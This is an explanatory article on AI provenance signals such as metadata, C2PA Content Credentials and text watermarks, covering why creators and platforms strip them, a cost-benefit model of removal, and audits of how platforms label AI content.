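# Why people and platforms remove provenance signals from AI-generated content

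## The marks on AI-generated content and the people who handle them

Companies that run generative AI systems increasingly mark what those systems produce. The mark may be a logo in the corner of a video, a line of data inside an image file, or a statistical pattern in the wording of an essay. Each of these is a provenance signal, which is anything in or attached to a piece of content that records where it came from, in this case that an AI system made or altered it.

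Such marks spread quickly in 2026, largely because of law. Since 2 August the European Union has required AI providers (the companies whose systems generate the content) to mark their output if they serve its market. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), about 190 organisations have signed the code of practice that goes with the rule. But after a provider marks a file, designers edit it, clients republish it, and platforms shrink it to fit a phone screen. Many of them have no reason to protect the mark, and some would rather not have it.

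### Four kinds of signal

Embedded metadata, the oldest of these marks, consists of descriptive fields stored in a file alongside the picture. Cameras write the EXIF format, which holds details such as the model and the time of exposure. The IPTC format, named after the news industry's standards body, holds captions, credits and rights. XMP, which came from Adobe, is a more general container. Ordinary photo software can easily read and change these fields. They are unsigned, so a false date looks the same as a true one. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report on how well these methods hold up, therefore advise public verification tools to stick to results they can validate.

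Content Credentials are also metadata, but with a cryptographic signature. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose steering committee includes Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signature exposes tampering but offers no protection against deletion, because removing the whole block of data leaves an ordinary file. The standards body IPTC (2026) describes the data as "removable by design", because many legitimate tools discard metadata and forcing it to persist might break them.

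A visible mark is a logo or notice in the image or video itself. Anyone can read it without software, and it goes wherever the picture goes unless someone crops it out. It is harder for software to read, and it is easy to fake, since anyone can paste an AI logo onto a real photograph.

An invisible watermark is a pattern in the pixels, sound or word choices that a detector can find but people do not notice. It usually stores very little, perhaps only an identifying number that points to a record elsewhere. Robust versions can survive cropping, colour changes and screenshots, though detection is probabilistic and sometimes wrong. Some companies keep the detector in-house, some license it to journalists or platforms, and a few publish it. Keeping a detector private helps protect the watermark, because someone with unlimited access can study the detector's results and work out how to defeat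 the mark.

| Signal | What it stores | Where it sits | Who can read it | After copying the file | After a screenshot | After recompression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded metadata | Date, device, caption, credit, sometimes AI use | Fields inside the file | Anyone with common software | Stays | Gone | Depends on the software |
| Content Credentials | Signed record of origin and edits | Signed block in the file, sometimes a copy online | Anyone with a C2PA reader | Stays | Gone | Fails the check unless the tool signs again |
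| Visible mark | Logo or short notice | In the picture | Any viewer | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Invisible watermark | An identifier or a yes/no signal | In the pixels, sound or words | Whoever has the detector | Stays | Often stays | Usually stays |

### One image, from generator to upload

Suppose a freelance designer asks an image generator for a picture of a brass desk lamp, to go in an online shop.

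When the generator writes the file, its software also creates a C2PA manifest, the technical name for a Content Credential. C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, divides the manifest into assertions, a claim and a signature. Each assertion is a statement about the file, such as which software created it, when, or that its source was a trained model. One assertion contains a cryptographic hash, a short number that the software computes from the file's contents and that changes if even one pixel does. The claim lists all the assertions, and the software signs it with a private key. All three parts go into the JPEG.

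The designer opens the picture of the lamp in an editing program that supports the standard, crops it and warms the colours. C2PA recommends a new manifest at significant moments such as an export, so the program writes one, with a new hash and signature. The generator's manifest goes inside it as a record of an "ingredient". The program has to check that older manifest when it imports the picture and record the result, because the finished file will not contain the original pixels and nobody can recompute their hash later.

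After the upload, a platform that reads Content Credentials checks that the signer's certificate traces back to a list of trusted issuers, recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the recorded one. A match means that the file has not changed since export and that, according to the signers, its history begins with an AI generator, but the check does not show whether the lamp exists.

This chain is easy to break by accident. If the designer uses an editor that ignores the standard, the old manifest is either lost or kept with a hash that no longer matches. Platforms also tend to make smaller copies of uploads, and each copy has a different hash, so the platform must sign each one again or serve it without valid credentials. LinkedIn shows a "cr" pin on images with valid credentials, but IPTC reports that the displayed copy no longer contains the data behind the pin, so a viewer who saves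 the image cannot check its credentials.

The standard's remedy is a combination called Durable Content Credentials. The provider keeps a copy of the manifest in an online registry and hides a watermark in the image's pixels that points to that copy, or stores a fingerprint of the image for matching. Google's Gemini model already adds both C2PA data and Google's SynthID watermark to its images, and OpenAI has announced the same pairing.

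### How a text watermark works

Text is harder to mark because it often travels without a file. When someone copies a paragraph from a chat window into an email, any metadata stays behind. *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, makes the same point about text and file-level metadata. The signal therefore has to be in the words themselves.

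A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about the day's weather that breaks off after "cold and". A model would almost never continue with "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" both fit, and a random number normally decides between them. Watermarking computes that number from a secret key and the previous few words, so anyone with the key can check whether the text's word choices fit the key.

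Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024). A hash of the key and the last four tokens produces a seed, which assigns every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1, in effect a coin toss that only the key holder can repeat. The system draws two candidates using the model's own probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random. The full method is a knockout tournament, usually of 30 rounds, with fresh scores in each.

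Raschka's (2026) slides on Claude's watermark give illustrative odds for the word after "cold and": grey 0.50, overcast 0.30, gloomy 0.15, cloudy 0.05. If the seed gives overcast and cloudy a 1 and the other two a 0, then after one round overcast comes out about half the time instead of 30%, and grey drops to just under a third. Different preceding words would produce a different seed, which might favour grey. Averaged over all possible seeds, every word keeps exactly its original odds, which is why readers don't notice the watermark. When Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without a watermark, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01%, well within chance.

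To detect the mark, the software recomputes each seed, looks up the score of the word that actually appears, and takes the average:

Score(x) = (1 / mT) · Σₜ Σₗ gₗ(xₜ, rₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens, m the number of rounds, rₜ the seed at position t, and gₗ the 0-or-1 score in round l. The scores average about 0.5 in ordinary text and higher in watermarked text.

The watermark raises a word's expected score more when the model had more choice. For a single round, the expected score of a watermarked word is 0.75 − 0.25 · Σp², where Σp² is the sum of the squared probabilities of the candidates. For the weather sentence, that gives about 0.66. In Anthropic's contrasting example, "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", only "Mathematica" fits. Its probability is close to 1, so the expected score is about 0.5, the same as for text with no watermark. The same is true of "2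 + 2 =" and of much computer code, where a different word would break the program.

Detection fails on short passages because an average over few tokens varies more by chance. The one-round average of unmarked text typically strays about 0.1 from 0.5 over 25 tokens, and about 0.025 over 400 tokens. A lift of 0.16 could therefore be chance in the short passage but not in the long one. Most words in real prose leave less freedom of choice than the weather example, but extra rounds add evidence, each a little less than the one before. The United Nations University (UNU) notes that the EU code exempts text under 200 tokens from marking.

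### Signals and labels

An AI label is a notice that a platform or publisher shows its audience, such as "AI info" under a post, and is separate from a signal. A signal may or may not trigger a label, and a label can appear without a signal if the uploader ticked a box to disclose AI use. Visible marks resemble labels because viewers can read them, but they are part of the picture rather than the page around it.

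Young and colleagues posted one image with Content Credentials, made in Microsoft's Designer tool, to five platforms. LinkedIn displayed its pin automatically. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube showed a label after the uploader chose to disclose. IPTC lists TikTok as labelling uploads automatically when the C2PA data indicates AI, so the outcome may depend on the file or the upload route. The platforms also differed in the wording of their labels and in how many clicks a viewer needed to reach the details.

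Labels also lose detail. Young and colleagues describe a real photograph to which someone makes one trivial edit with an AI tool. The manifest can record the edit and the region it changed, but a crude checker that reads only the watermark might report the whole picture as AI-generated. This could happen by accident to a photographer who only retouched a corner, and a malicious person could use it to discredit a genuine photo.

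### Who gains and who pays

The provider adds the signals and bears the direct burden, which is small during generation. In tests by Dathathri and colleagues, SynthID-Text slowed Gemma 7B, an open model, by 0.57%. Running detectors and registries probably takes more resources. Adding the signals lets the provider meet its legal duty, and Anthropic gives compliance as its reason for watermarking.

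The designer gets much less out of it. A photographer can use Content Credentials to show that a picture is authentic and unaltered. The lamp's credentials mostly show that software made it. They don't have to identify the designer (Claude's marks contain nothing that identifies a user), but they can cause an AI label to appear on the finished work where customers will see it.

A shop that buys an AI-generated picture also gets its mark, perhaps without knowing it, and the same is true of clients who buy writing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that a communications team using Claude only to tidy, translate or format a press release could put an AI watermark on a document that people wrote. Anthropic's explanation only partly addresses this concern. Light proofreading leaves nearly all the human's words in place, so the watermark has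 little to attach to, but a translation carries it throughout because Claude picks every word. The detector also cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

According to IPTC, provenance credentials let platforms label content automatically at scale, give audiences a reason to trust what they see, and give moderators another input. But platforms have to preserve the credentials in every resized copy and design a display people understand. Some platforms discard metadata on upload.

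Viewers stand to gain the most from the marks but are the least able to check them. Web browsers do not show Content Credentials without a plugin. Anthropic's free public tool, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, reads the credential in a file but does not check text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the text detector is limited to eligible organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, along with some businesses that have duties under the Act.

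IPTC hopes that a missing credential will one day be enough to warn viewers. The NSA and its partners caution against inferring much from a missing one, because people withhold provenance data for legitimate reasons, including privacy. For now, their caution is safer, because a viewer usually cannot tell whether an unmarked image never had a signal or lost it before it reached the screen.

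## What counts as removal, and when it pays

An AI picture can be unmarked even when nobody tried to hide anything. Someone may have deleted the mark, but a resizing tool may also have dropped it, or the customer may have paid for a plan that never added one.

People want to remove AI watermarks because they are evidence that content is inauthentic. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) notes that an AI watermark should therefore be hard to remove, while a traditional watermark, which is evidence of authenticity, should be hard to forge.

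### Five routes to a missing or false signal

| Term | What happens | Simple example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The signal disappears as a side effect of ordinary processing | A messaging app recompresses a photo and drops its metadata |
| Removal | Someone deliberately deletes or disables the signal | A seller runs a picture through a tool that scrubs watermarks |
| Avoidance | Someone picks a tool, plan or provider that adds no signal | A student uses an open model with no watermark |
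| Failure to disclose | Someone who ought to tell the audience about AI use keeps quiet | An uploader leaves a platform's AI box unticked |
| Forgery | Someone replaces a true signal with a false one, or adds a false one | A prankster puts an AI watermark on a real news photo |

Failure to disclose need not touch the signal at all. An uploader can leave every mark intact and simply keep quiet.

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) similarly require anyone who publishes AI content to declare it, and forbid anyone to "maliciously" delete, alter, fabricate or conceal a label. The rules therefore cover failure to disclose, removal and forgery. Avoidance is lawful within limits. A user may ask for output without a visible label if the service agreement spells out the user's duty to label it, and the provider must then keep logs for at least six months. The rules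 do not mention loss, which presumably falls outside the ban because it isn't malicious.

### Hard cases

Suppose the designer with the brass lamp exports a smaller copy for the shop's page, and the export drops the Content Credentials. This is removal if the designer chose that setting to get rid of the credentials, but loss if the designer wanted a smaller file so the page would load faster and would have exported it the same way had there been no credentials. The file would be identical in either case, so examining it would not show which had happened.

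Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, analysed 43 bills and laws, nearly all American, and found seven that would forbid anyone to remove a disclosure. Compressing an image or tidying the spaces in a text can wipe out a mark, so ordinary work could break such a law. Only an Ohio bill limited the ban to people acting "with the purpose of concealing" AI use, and Fábrega and colleagues doubt that even this draws a clear line. US copyright law has used a similar test of intent since 1998. Signatories to the EU code of practice likewise must not intentionally strip metadata marks from material they process, and their terms must forbid users to do so, according to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Providers' marks should survive both typical processing, such as screenshots, and malicious removal, according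 to *Transparency of AI-generated content* by the law firm Slaughter and May.

Sometimes no single person is responsible for the loss of a watermark. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) describes text that passes through search systems, summarisers, data-cleaning software and platforms in turn. Each step can weaken the watermark a little, until a detector can no longer find it.

A parent might retouch a family photo with an AI tool and then clear the file's metadata so that strangers can't find the house. The parent means to delete the location, but the "remove everything" command also deletes the note about AI editing, which the parent may never have noticed. The AI signal is better described as lost than removed.

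Rewriting every sentence of a chatbot's draft is harder to classify. Anthropic concedes that replacing every word erases Claude's watermark, and adds that it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. If the writer rewrote the draft because it was dull, this counts as loss, and it matters little because the mark recorded word choices that no longer exist. Feeding the draft to a paraphrasing tool just to beat a detector counts as removal. Either way, the structure and ideas may still come from the AI, so a writer whose editor asks about AI help still has something to disclose. When a person writes the text and AI merely assists with standard editing, the EU Act doesn't require a mark, though it doesn't forbid one, according to the copyright research centre CREATe.

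Buying a plan without a logo is avoidance, because there was never a logo to remove. California's law makes the visible mark the user's choice, as Fábrega and colleagues note, but requires the provider to add a hidden one. The customer may therefore have escaped only the visible mark. Avoidance can also be hard to tell from ordinary use. Anthropic warns that several older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature, which controls how varied the word choices are. A developer might change that setting to avoid the watermark or to get livelier prose.

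People can choose not to disclose AI use only if they know about it. Of the 43 documents that Fábrega and colleagues read, 26 make users of AI tools responsible for disclosure. But phone cameras routinely enhance photos with AI, and spelling correction is often AI-based, so some users would break a broadly worded rule without knowing it.

A forger can give an AI image false evidence of a camera origin or make a real photograph look artificial. Young and colleagues call these "reversal" attacks. According to *Reject and Report* (2026), a forger needs only a single watermarked image and a substitute for the provider's model to copy that watermark onto an unrelated picture. The forger could use this to blame a company for a vile image it never produced, or to discredit genuine evidence. Susser and colleagues explain that many text and image watermarks use the same secret key to add and detect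 the mark, so anyone with the key needed for detection can also forge the mark.

When a publisher replaces a photo's provenance record with its own, this counts as removal if the new record is true and as forgery if it names a false origin. An older version of C2PA's guidance advises against such replacement because it completely changes the file's provenance, but accepts that a publisher may have good reason to discard the details of capture and editing.

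### Good reasons to strip a file

Public bodies and press groups encourage people to delete metadata. The Massachusetts Comptroller's *Remove personal info from photos and videos before sharing publicly* warns that a raw photo can reveal a name, an exact location and the type of phone, and tells people to clear the data before posting. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Metadata 101* gives journalists similar advice and offers a tool for cleaning documents, since Word files and PDFs can reveal who worked on them. The messaging app Signal strips photo metadata automatically.

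File metadata can expose people who need to stay anonymous. Columbia Journalism Review recounts how the reporter Quinn Norton photographed a source from the file-sharing site Pirate Bay in his living room and wanted to hide his identity even from her editor. Cropping out his face would not have been enough, because the file's EXIF data held the location of his home and a thumbnail of the uncropped picture. She sent a screenshot instead. *Harms modelling in the C2PA*, by the human rights group WITNESS, warns that an activist might include a location by accident and become a target.

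Content Credentials could add a verified name to such a file. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (July 2026) explores this in seven scenarios, one of which is quoted at length in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026). In that scenario, a documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her foreign distributors require it. By default, the software attaches the name, email address and country she entered at installation to every file she exports. The switch that turns this off is in an advanced settings panel she has never opened. Late in production she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition, and she decides to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad. She exports it as usual, with her name attached.

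No AI made or altered her footage, so stripping the credentials would have misled nobody about AI. But the press group would have had less evidence that the clip was genuine, and missing credentials can themselves lower trust in a file, as the World Privacy Forum, a research group, observes in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*. She needed a way to remove her name and keep the rest. The standard lets people redact some statements but not all, and according to its own harm assessment, redacted information may sometimes remain accessible. The standard also calls for creators to opt in, though a particular product can override that. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes signatures that would reveal only selected facts about the signer, but C2PA would have to extend its specification to support them.

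The EU code reduces the conflict by encouraging providers to keep private details and the AI notice in separate parts of the metadata. A person could then delete the private details and leave the notice. WITNESS supports provenance technology as long as it comes with safeguards.

Researchers also remove marks, because they can't measure how well a watermark resists attack without attacking it. Fábrega and colleagues warn that a blanket ban on removal could make this research a crime.

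### The removal condition

Leaving aside whether removal is justified, it pays when

qL + A > C + pS

The left side is what a person gains by removing the signal. Here q is the chance that the signal, if left alone, leads to a label or to identification, and L is the loss if it does. A seller might lose a few sales, while the filmmaker might lose her freedom. A is the value of a clean appearance, which matters for a logo in the corner and is zero for an invisible mark. The right side is what the person expects to lose by removing the signal. C covers the money and time spent on removal and any loss of quality, p is the chance of getting caught, and S is the sanction.

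Here is the lamp picture example again, with invented numbers. The designer thinks there is a 50% chance that the hidden signal will trigger an AI label (q = 0.5) and that a label would cost $300 in sales (L). The mark is invisible, so A = 0. Removing it costs $5 in time and software, and there is a 2% chance that the platform will notice and impose a penalty worth $1,000.

Gain: 0.5 × $300 + $0 = $150

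Cost: $5 + 0.02 × $1,000 = $25

Removal comes out ahead by $125. With the penalty unchanged, the chance of getting caught would have to rise from 2% to more than 14.5% to reverse that. If the chance stayed at 2%, the penalty would have to exceed $7,250. Removal would also stop paying if the label's cost, L, fell below $50 and everything else stayed the same.

The platform can also change the answer without meaning to. If the signal is only metadata and the platform discards metadata from every upload, q falls to zero, and the designer would be spending $25 to prevent something that wasn't going to happen. In this example, removal stops paying once q drops below about 0.083, which happens if the platform strips metadata from slightly more than five files in six. A low rate of deliberate removal could therefore mean that creators don't mind the signals, or that platforms are already removing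 them.

The inequality assumes that removal works completely, but deleting the metadata would leave any watermark in the pixels. If the chance of a label fell only from 0.5 to 0.45, the designer would save $15 and still face $25 in costs. So q is better read as the *drop* in the chance of a label.

People can weigh removal against other options on the same terms. Suppose a rival generator adds no signals and charges $20 more a month. Switching would cost less than removing a single mark, and it might carry no sanction. Not disclosing that the content is AI-generated is cheaper still, but it fails wherever a platform reads the signal automatically.

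Susser and colleagues suggest using watermarks to measure how much AI content there is on a platform as a whole, much as epidemiologists test wastewater, without labelling or punishing anyone individually. L would then be close to zero for each creator, so creators would have little reason to remove watermarks. But viewers would no longer learn whether a particular picture was AI-generated, which is the information that labelling rules are meant to provide.

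### People who don't do the sum

The filmmaker shows how the condition can fail. It implies that she should remove her name at once, since exposure could ruin her and the switch takes a few clicks, but she leaves it in because she doesn't know it is there. People can be expected not to know about hidden marks. The Chinese central government defines an implicit label as one that users do not easily perceive or know of. Young and colleagues also report general confusion about what provenance methods are for and how reliable they are.

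People who know about a signal may still misjudge it, and their decision to remove it depends on their own estimates of q and p. For example, a writer who wrongly believes that Claude's watermark identifies users may spend an evening rewriting a memo to hide their identity.

Some people remove provenance signals out of habit. Someone who has learned to strip the metadata from every photo before posting does the same to AI images, without thinking about labels or sanctions, and Signal does it automatically for its users. Others act on principle. An illustrator might leave the mark in place at a loss because buyers deserve to know, and a privacy campaigner might strip every file regardless of the consequences. Adding a term for conscience to the inequality would make it compatible with any choice, so it would no longer explain why people choose as they do.

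Removal probably pays best for people who publish in bulk for money. A shop with hundreds of listings can find out whether labelled pictures sell worse and spread the cost of a removal tool over all its listings. Susser and colleagues expect scale to make removal harder, because disabling watermarks across a whole media ecosystem would be complicated even for skilled attackers. That is plausible, but the shop only has to remove them from its own pictures.

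## What platforms do with provenance metadata, and why

Whether the designer gains anything by removing the signal from the lamp picture depends partly on what the platform does with the file. Social networks stripped metadata from photographs for years before anyone asked them to look for signs of AI, and much of their current practice dates from then.

### What photographers put in their files

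A news photograph can pass from photographer to agency to newspaper to website, and the people who end up with it usually can't ask the photographer what it shows. IPTC fields carry that information inside the file. Photographers or picture desks type them in, and the four that IPTC most wants websites to display are the caption, creator, copyright notice and credit line. The camera itself fills in the EXIF fields, which can include GPS coordinates (*A Classification Engine for Image Ballistics of Social Data*, 2016), so a photographer may publish a location without meaning to.

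Professionals wanted platforms to keep the typed fields because a buyer who finds an anonymous picture doesn't know whom to pay. In IPTC's *Many social media sites still remove image rights information from photos* (2016), Michael Steidl, then IPTC's managing director, also mentioned tracking where images go and making them searchable. infoDOCKET's *Facebook, Twitter Called Out for Deleting Photo Metadata* (2013) carried a news report that photographers who promoted their work on those sites might be losing their legal rights to it. Some photographers later took this grievance to court.

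IPTC's first test covered 15 services. *Social Sites Strip Photographer Metadata* (Pickerell, 2013) reported that Google+ and Dropbox scored best, while Facebook, Flickr and Twitter removed data. But Steidl told Apogee Photo Magazine that eight of the services, including Pinterest and Tumblr, kept the metadata whenever a user could save the file to a computer, so about half had found keeping it practical. When IPTC tested 15 sites again in 2016, ten removed at least some metadata from downloaded pictures, and only Behance, a portfolio site for designers, did well at both keeping and displaying it.

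IPTC's *Social Media Sites Photo Metadata Test Results 2019* (2019) reports that sites treated photo metadata very differently. The working group uploaded a reference image with known values in many metadata fields, looked at what each site displayed, then saved or downloaded the image and checked which values remained. Google Drive left the original file unchanged. The stock photo sites Unsplash, Pexels and Pixabay stripped all metadata from saved and downloaded copies. Flickr let users download the original but, on the free account that IPTC tested, replaced the embedded creator's name with the account owner's.

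According to IPTC's *What does Facebook do with your photo metadata*, in 2019 Facebook kept a few fields about rights, such as the creator and the copyright notice, and deleted the rest, including everything in XMP format. It also added two values of its own. One began with the letters FBMD and stayed the same when a second user saved the picture and uploaded it again. The other looked like a unique identifier and changed with each upload. Newspapers called this tracking, but IPTC did not guess at the purpose and found no explanation from Facebook. Facebook could evidently choose which fields to keep and add its own when they were useful to it. Its parent company, Meta, now records AI use in the pictures its own generator makes, and according to IPTC (2026) it does so in XMP, the format Facebook was deleting in 2019.

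### The old reasons, applied to an AI credential

Metadata takes up space in every copy that a platform stores and sends. Suppose, hypothetically, that it adds 10 KB to each picture. That would matter little for a 300 KB photo, but it would make a 20 KB thumbnail 50% larger, and a billion views of that thumbnail would add 10 terabytes of traffic. A Content Credential can be larger than a caption because it includes a signature, certificates and often the manifests of earlier versions. Size is a decent reason to leave credentials out of thumbnails but a poor reason to delete them altogether, because C2PA lets a platform store the manifest outside the file. The simplest AI notice also takes up very little space, since IPTC's Digital Source Type field uses a 70-character web address to record that a model generated the picture.

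Platforms probably delete much of this metadata without anyone deciding to. Their software decodes an upload into pixels and compresses them again, which loses the metadata unless a programmer has added a step to copy it. *A Classification Engine for Image Ballistics* found that Facebook, Twitter, Telegram, WhatsApp and Instagram recompressed every image, while Google+, Tumblr, Tinypic and Imgur did so only above a certain size. Twitter also shrank pictures larger than 3 MB or 4,096 pixels a side, according to *Robust Image Identification for Double-Compressed JPEG Images* (2018). In IPTC's 2016 test, some sites kept the metadata at the original size but lost it when they rescaled the picture. Steidl thought the sites' own quality checkers might not have known about the loss.

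Re-encoding makes a signed credential harder to preserve than a caption, because the platform has to do the extra work of signing each new copy. At least one large platform already does something similar. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac et al., 2026), an audit of AI labelling on four platforms, found that TikTok consistently attached signed data recording its own AI label to the test posts the researchers downloaded. Re-encoding is a good explanation of how credentials get lost, but it doesn't mean that a platform must lose them.

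Privacy is the best of the old reasons for removing metadata. *Robust Image Identification* gives it as the reason social networks delete most metadata. But a credential from an image generator typically says that a model made the picture, which doesn't reveal personal details such as an address. The filmmaker whose editing software signed her name to her footage is an exception, and a platform that strips everything helps people like her. Platforms can also keep some fields and drop others, as Facebook did in 2019. David Riecks, a photographer who worked on IPTC's 2016 test, wanted sites to find a "sweet spot" between preserving all metadata and removing it all. The EU code encourages separating private details from the AI notice, which would make this easier for AI credentials.

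Platforms also strip metadata for security, a less familiar reason. A stranger's file may contain data deliberately malformed to exploit a bug in the program that opens it. A simple defence is to rebuild each picture from its pixels and forward nothing else. Signed credentials carry the same risk, since a signature shows who signed the data but doesn't make it safe to open. However, a platform that reads credentials has already accepted the risk of opening them, so it can write a short, new record of what it found and send that instead of the original bytes.

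Platforms probably deleted the data mainly because they had little to gain from keeping it. They would have paid for the engineering, while photographers and their buyers would have benefited. Riecks attributed this to the business model, in which people who pay nothing "become the product". Platforms do have a reason to read AI credentials, which they can use to label or filter posts. But keeping a credential in the outgoing file mostly benefits others, such as a viewer who saves the picture or a rival platform where it is posted next.

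### Reading, deleting and labelling

A platform can read a provenance signal, delete it from the copies it serves, and show its audience a label, and it can do any of these without the others. LinkedIn does all three when it shows a "cr" pin on pictures whose displayed copies no longer contain the credential.

Outsiders can look at a post to see whether the platform labelled it, and download the file to see whether the platform deleted the metadata. They can only infer whether the platform read the metadata, because that happens on its servers. An automatic label suggests that the software read something. A missing label could mean that the software never looked, that it looked but could not interpret the data, or that the company read the data and did not disclose the result.

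Of the things platforms do with provenance metadata, deletion has the clearest evidence. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the file had a Content Credential with the words "Created using Generative AI". They then posted it to eight platforms with the default settings, and all eight stripped the credential. Only YouTube told viewers anything. Its notice was in the description, where people had to click to find it, and used the phrase "altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. The test covered one clip on one occasion, and it was harder for Meta and Pinterest, which had promised to label only images, than for TikTok and LinkedIn, which had promised to label AI video. But Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, all sit on the steering committee of the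 coalition behind the credential.

Nearly a year later, in September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a broader test. They used ten popular tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, then posted them to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the videos to YouTube as well. Fifteen of the files had a machine-readable AI signal before posting. When the researchers downloaded the posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could still detect, presumably because those tools look for watermarks in the pixels. Only TikTok and YouTube supplied any signed data with the downloads, and YouTube did so only for some of them.

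IPTC's Metawatch project, which collects images from websites and checks each one for a C2PA manifest, shows that credentials are very rare on the open web. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports 15 manifests among 6,845 images by July 2026, or 0.22%, up from 0.09% in May. Thirteen were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its picture, which typically happens when a content delivery network (the servers that send out copies of a site's images) recompresses the file. The sites with manifests were mostly news publishers, and four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own site. People sometimes cite these figures as evidence of stripping, but nobody knows how many of the 6,845 images ever had a credential, so the crawl can't separate images that lost theirs from images that never had one.

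Platforms have become considerably better at labelling AI content. Over three weeks in autumn 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI images and videos to five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second audit, in March 2026, for which it posted more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram did better than in the first audit.

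| Platform | Indicator, October 2025 | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Missed much of Meta's own AI output | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | Rate not published | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 55%, the best of the five | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | Only content from its in-app tool | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
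| X | Not tested | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | Missed much of Google's own AI output | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The figures in the last column come from different tools and far fewer files, all posted on one day from a single account per platform, so the size of Instagram's jump is uncertain. But even if Instagram's true rate in September was well below 82%, something must have changed on the platform since March.

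IPTC worked out most of the pattern behind the misses in March. OpenAI and Google recorded AI use inside a signed C2PA manifest, while Meta put the same statement in an ordinary IPTC field. Instagram seemed to check the IPTC field and ignore C2PA, while LinkedIn did the opposite. So Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube all missed, and LinkedIn caught everything from Google and OpenAI. Pinterest checked both places, but its software could read only OpenAI's simpler manifest, because Google's followed a different version of the C2PA specification. LinkedIn and Pinterest tied for first place at 67%, and each failed on one of the three companies' output. That is roughly the score one would expect if Indicator had used the three companies' tools equally.

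IPTC advised AI companies to write the notice in both places, but Indicator found that the result also depended on the device used for the upload.

By September some of these gaps had closed and others had opened. TikTok labelled the single Meta AI image that Rijsbosch and colleagues posted there, but it missed the image and video from OpenAI, although both had verifiable credentials. YouTube had labelled all of OpenAI's content in March but missed the OpenAI video in September. It did label a video from the generator Luma that had only a visible logo. That label may have come from the detection system YouTube introduced in May 2026, which doesn't seem to depend on the creator's software leaving a signal. Pinterest also says it has trained classifiers to spot AI images with no obvious markers, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The paper counts nine platforms that say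 they look for metadata or credentials.

### Why read a credential and then discard it?

Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helped drive the C2PA standard, told Indicator after the first audit that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. This makes more sense if the credential is seen as data for the upload system rather than as a message to viewers.

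When someone uploads an AI-generated picture with a provenance credential, one program reads the credential and records in the platform's database that it names an AI generator. Another program compresses the picture into several sizes. To show the post, the app fetches one of these copies and checks the database to decide whether to add a label. The label therefore works even if the copies don't carry the credential. Signing a credential for every copy would also make the platform vouch for each one.

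A platform can use the database entry to rank AI posts lower or send them to moderators without telling the audience. It can also change the label later, which is easier in a database than in millions of files already on people's phones. YouTube, for example, lets creators remove a label that its own detection system added, but not one based on more reliable evidence.

Whether a platform reads metadata before deleting it affects whether removing a signal is worthwhile. The last section's calculation treated removal as pointless (q is zero) on a platform that discards metadata, which is true only if the platform discards it before reading it. A platform that reads first can label the designer's post and then strip the file, so the designer still has a reason to remove the signal before posting. With Instagram's rates as a rough guide to q, and the same invented $300 loss and $25 total cost,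 removal would have brought the designer about $18 on average in March and about $222 in September. As platforms get better at reading metadata, the reward for removing it therefore rises, unless the chance of getting caught rises as well.

When a platform strips the metadata from an AI-generated picture, anyone who saves that picture and posts it on a second platform passes on a file without metadata, without intending to or using special software. The second platform then has only the pixels to go on. European Commission guidelines on elections recommend that labels stay with content when people share it again, as Rijsbosch and colleagues note, but stripping the metadata makes that very hard to do across platforms. The obvious remedy is for a platform to sign its own label into the file, as TikTok does, although this helps only if the next platform reads the label.

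### Self-interest or old engineering

The unfriendly explanation is that platforms earn money from attention, labels reduce attention, and several of the companies sell AI tools. Fast Company Middle East points out that social networks have spent two decades learning to detect copyright violations, nudity and spam, and finds it hard to believe that they cannot build a clearer AI label. Poynter links metadata stripping directly to platforms that put clicks above verification. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that tech companies have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and need only "the will to prioritize it".

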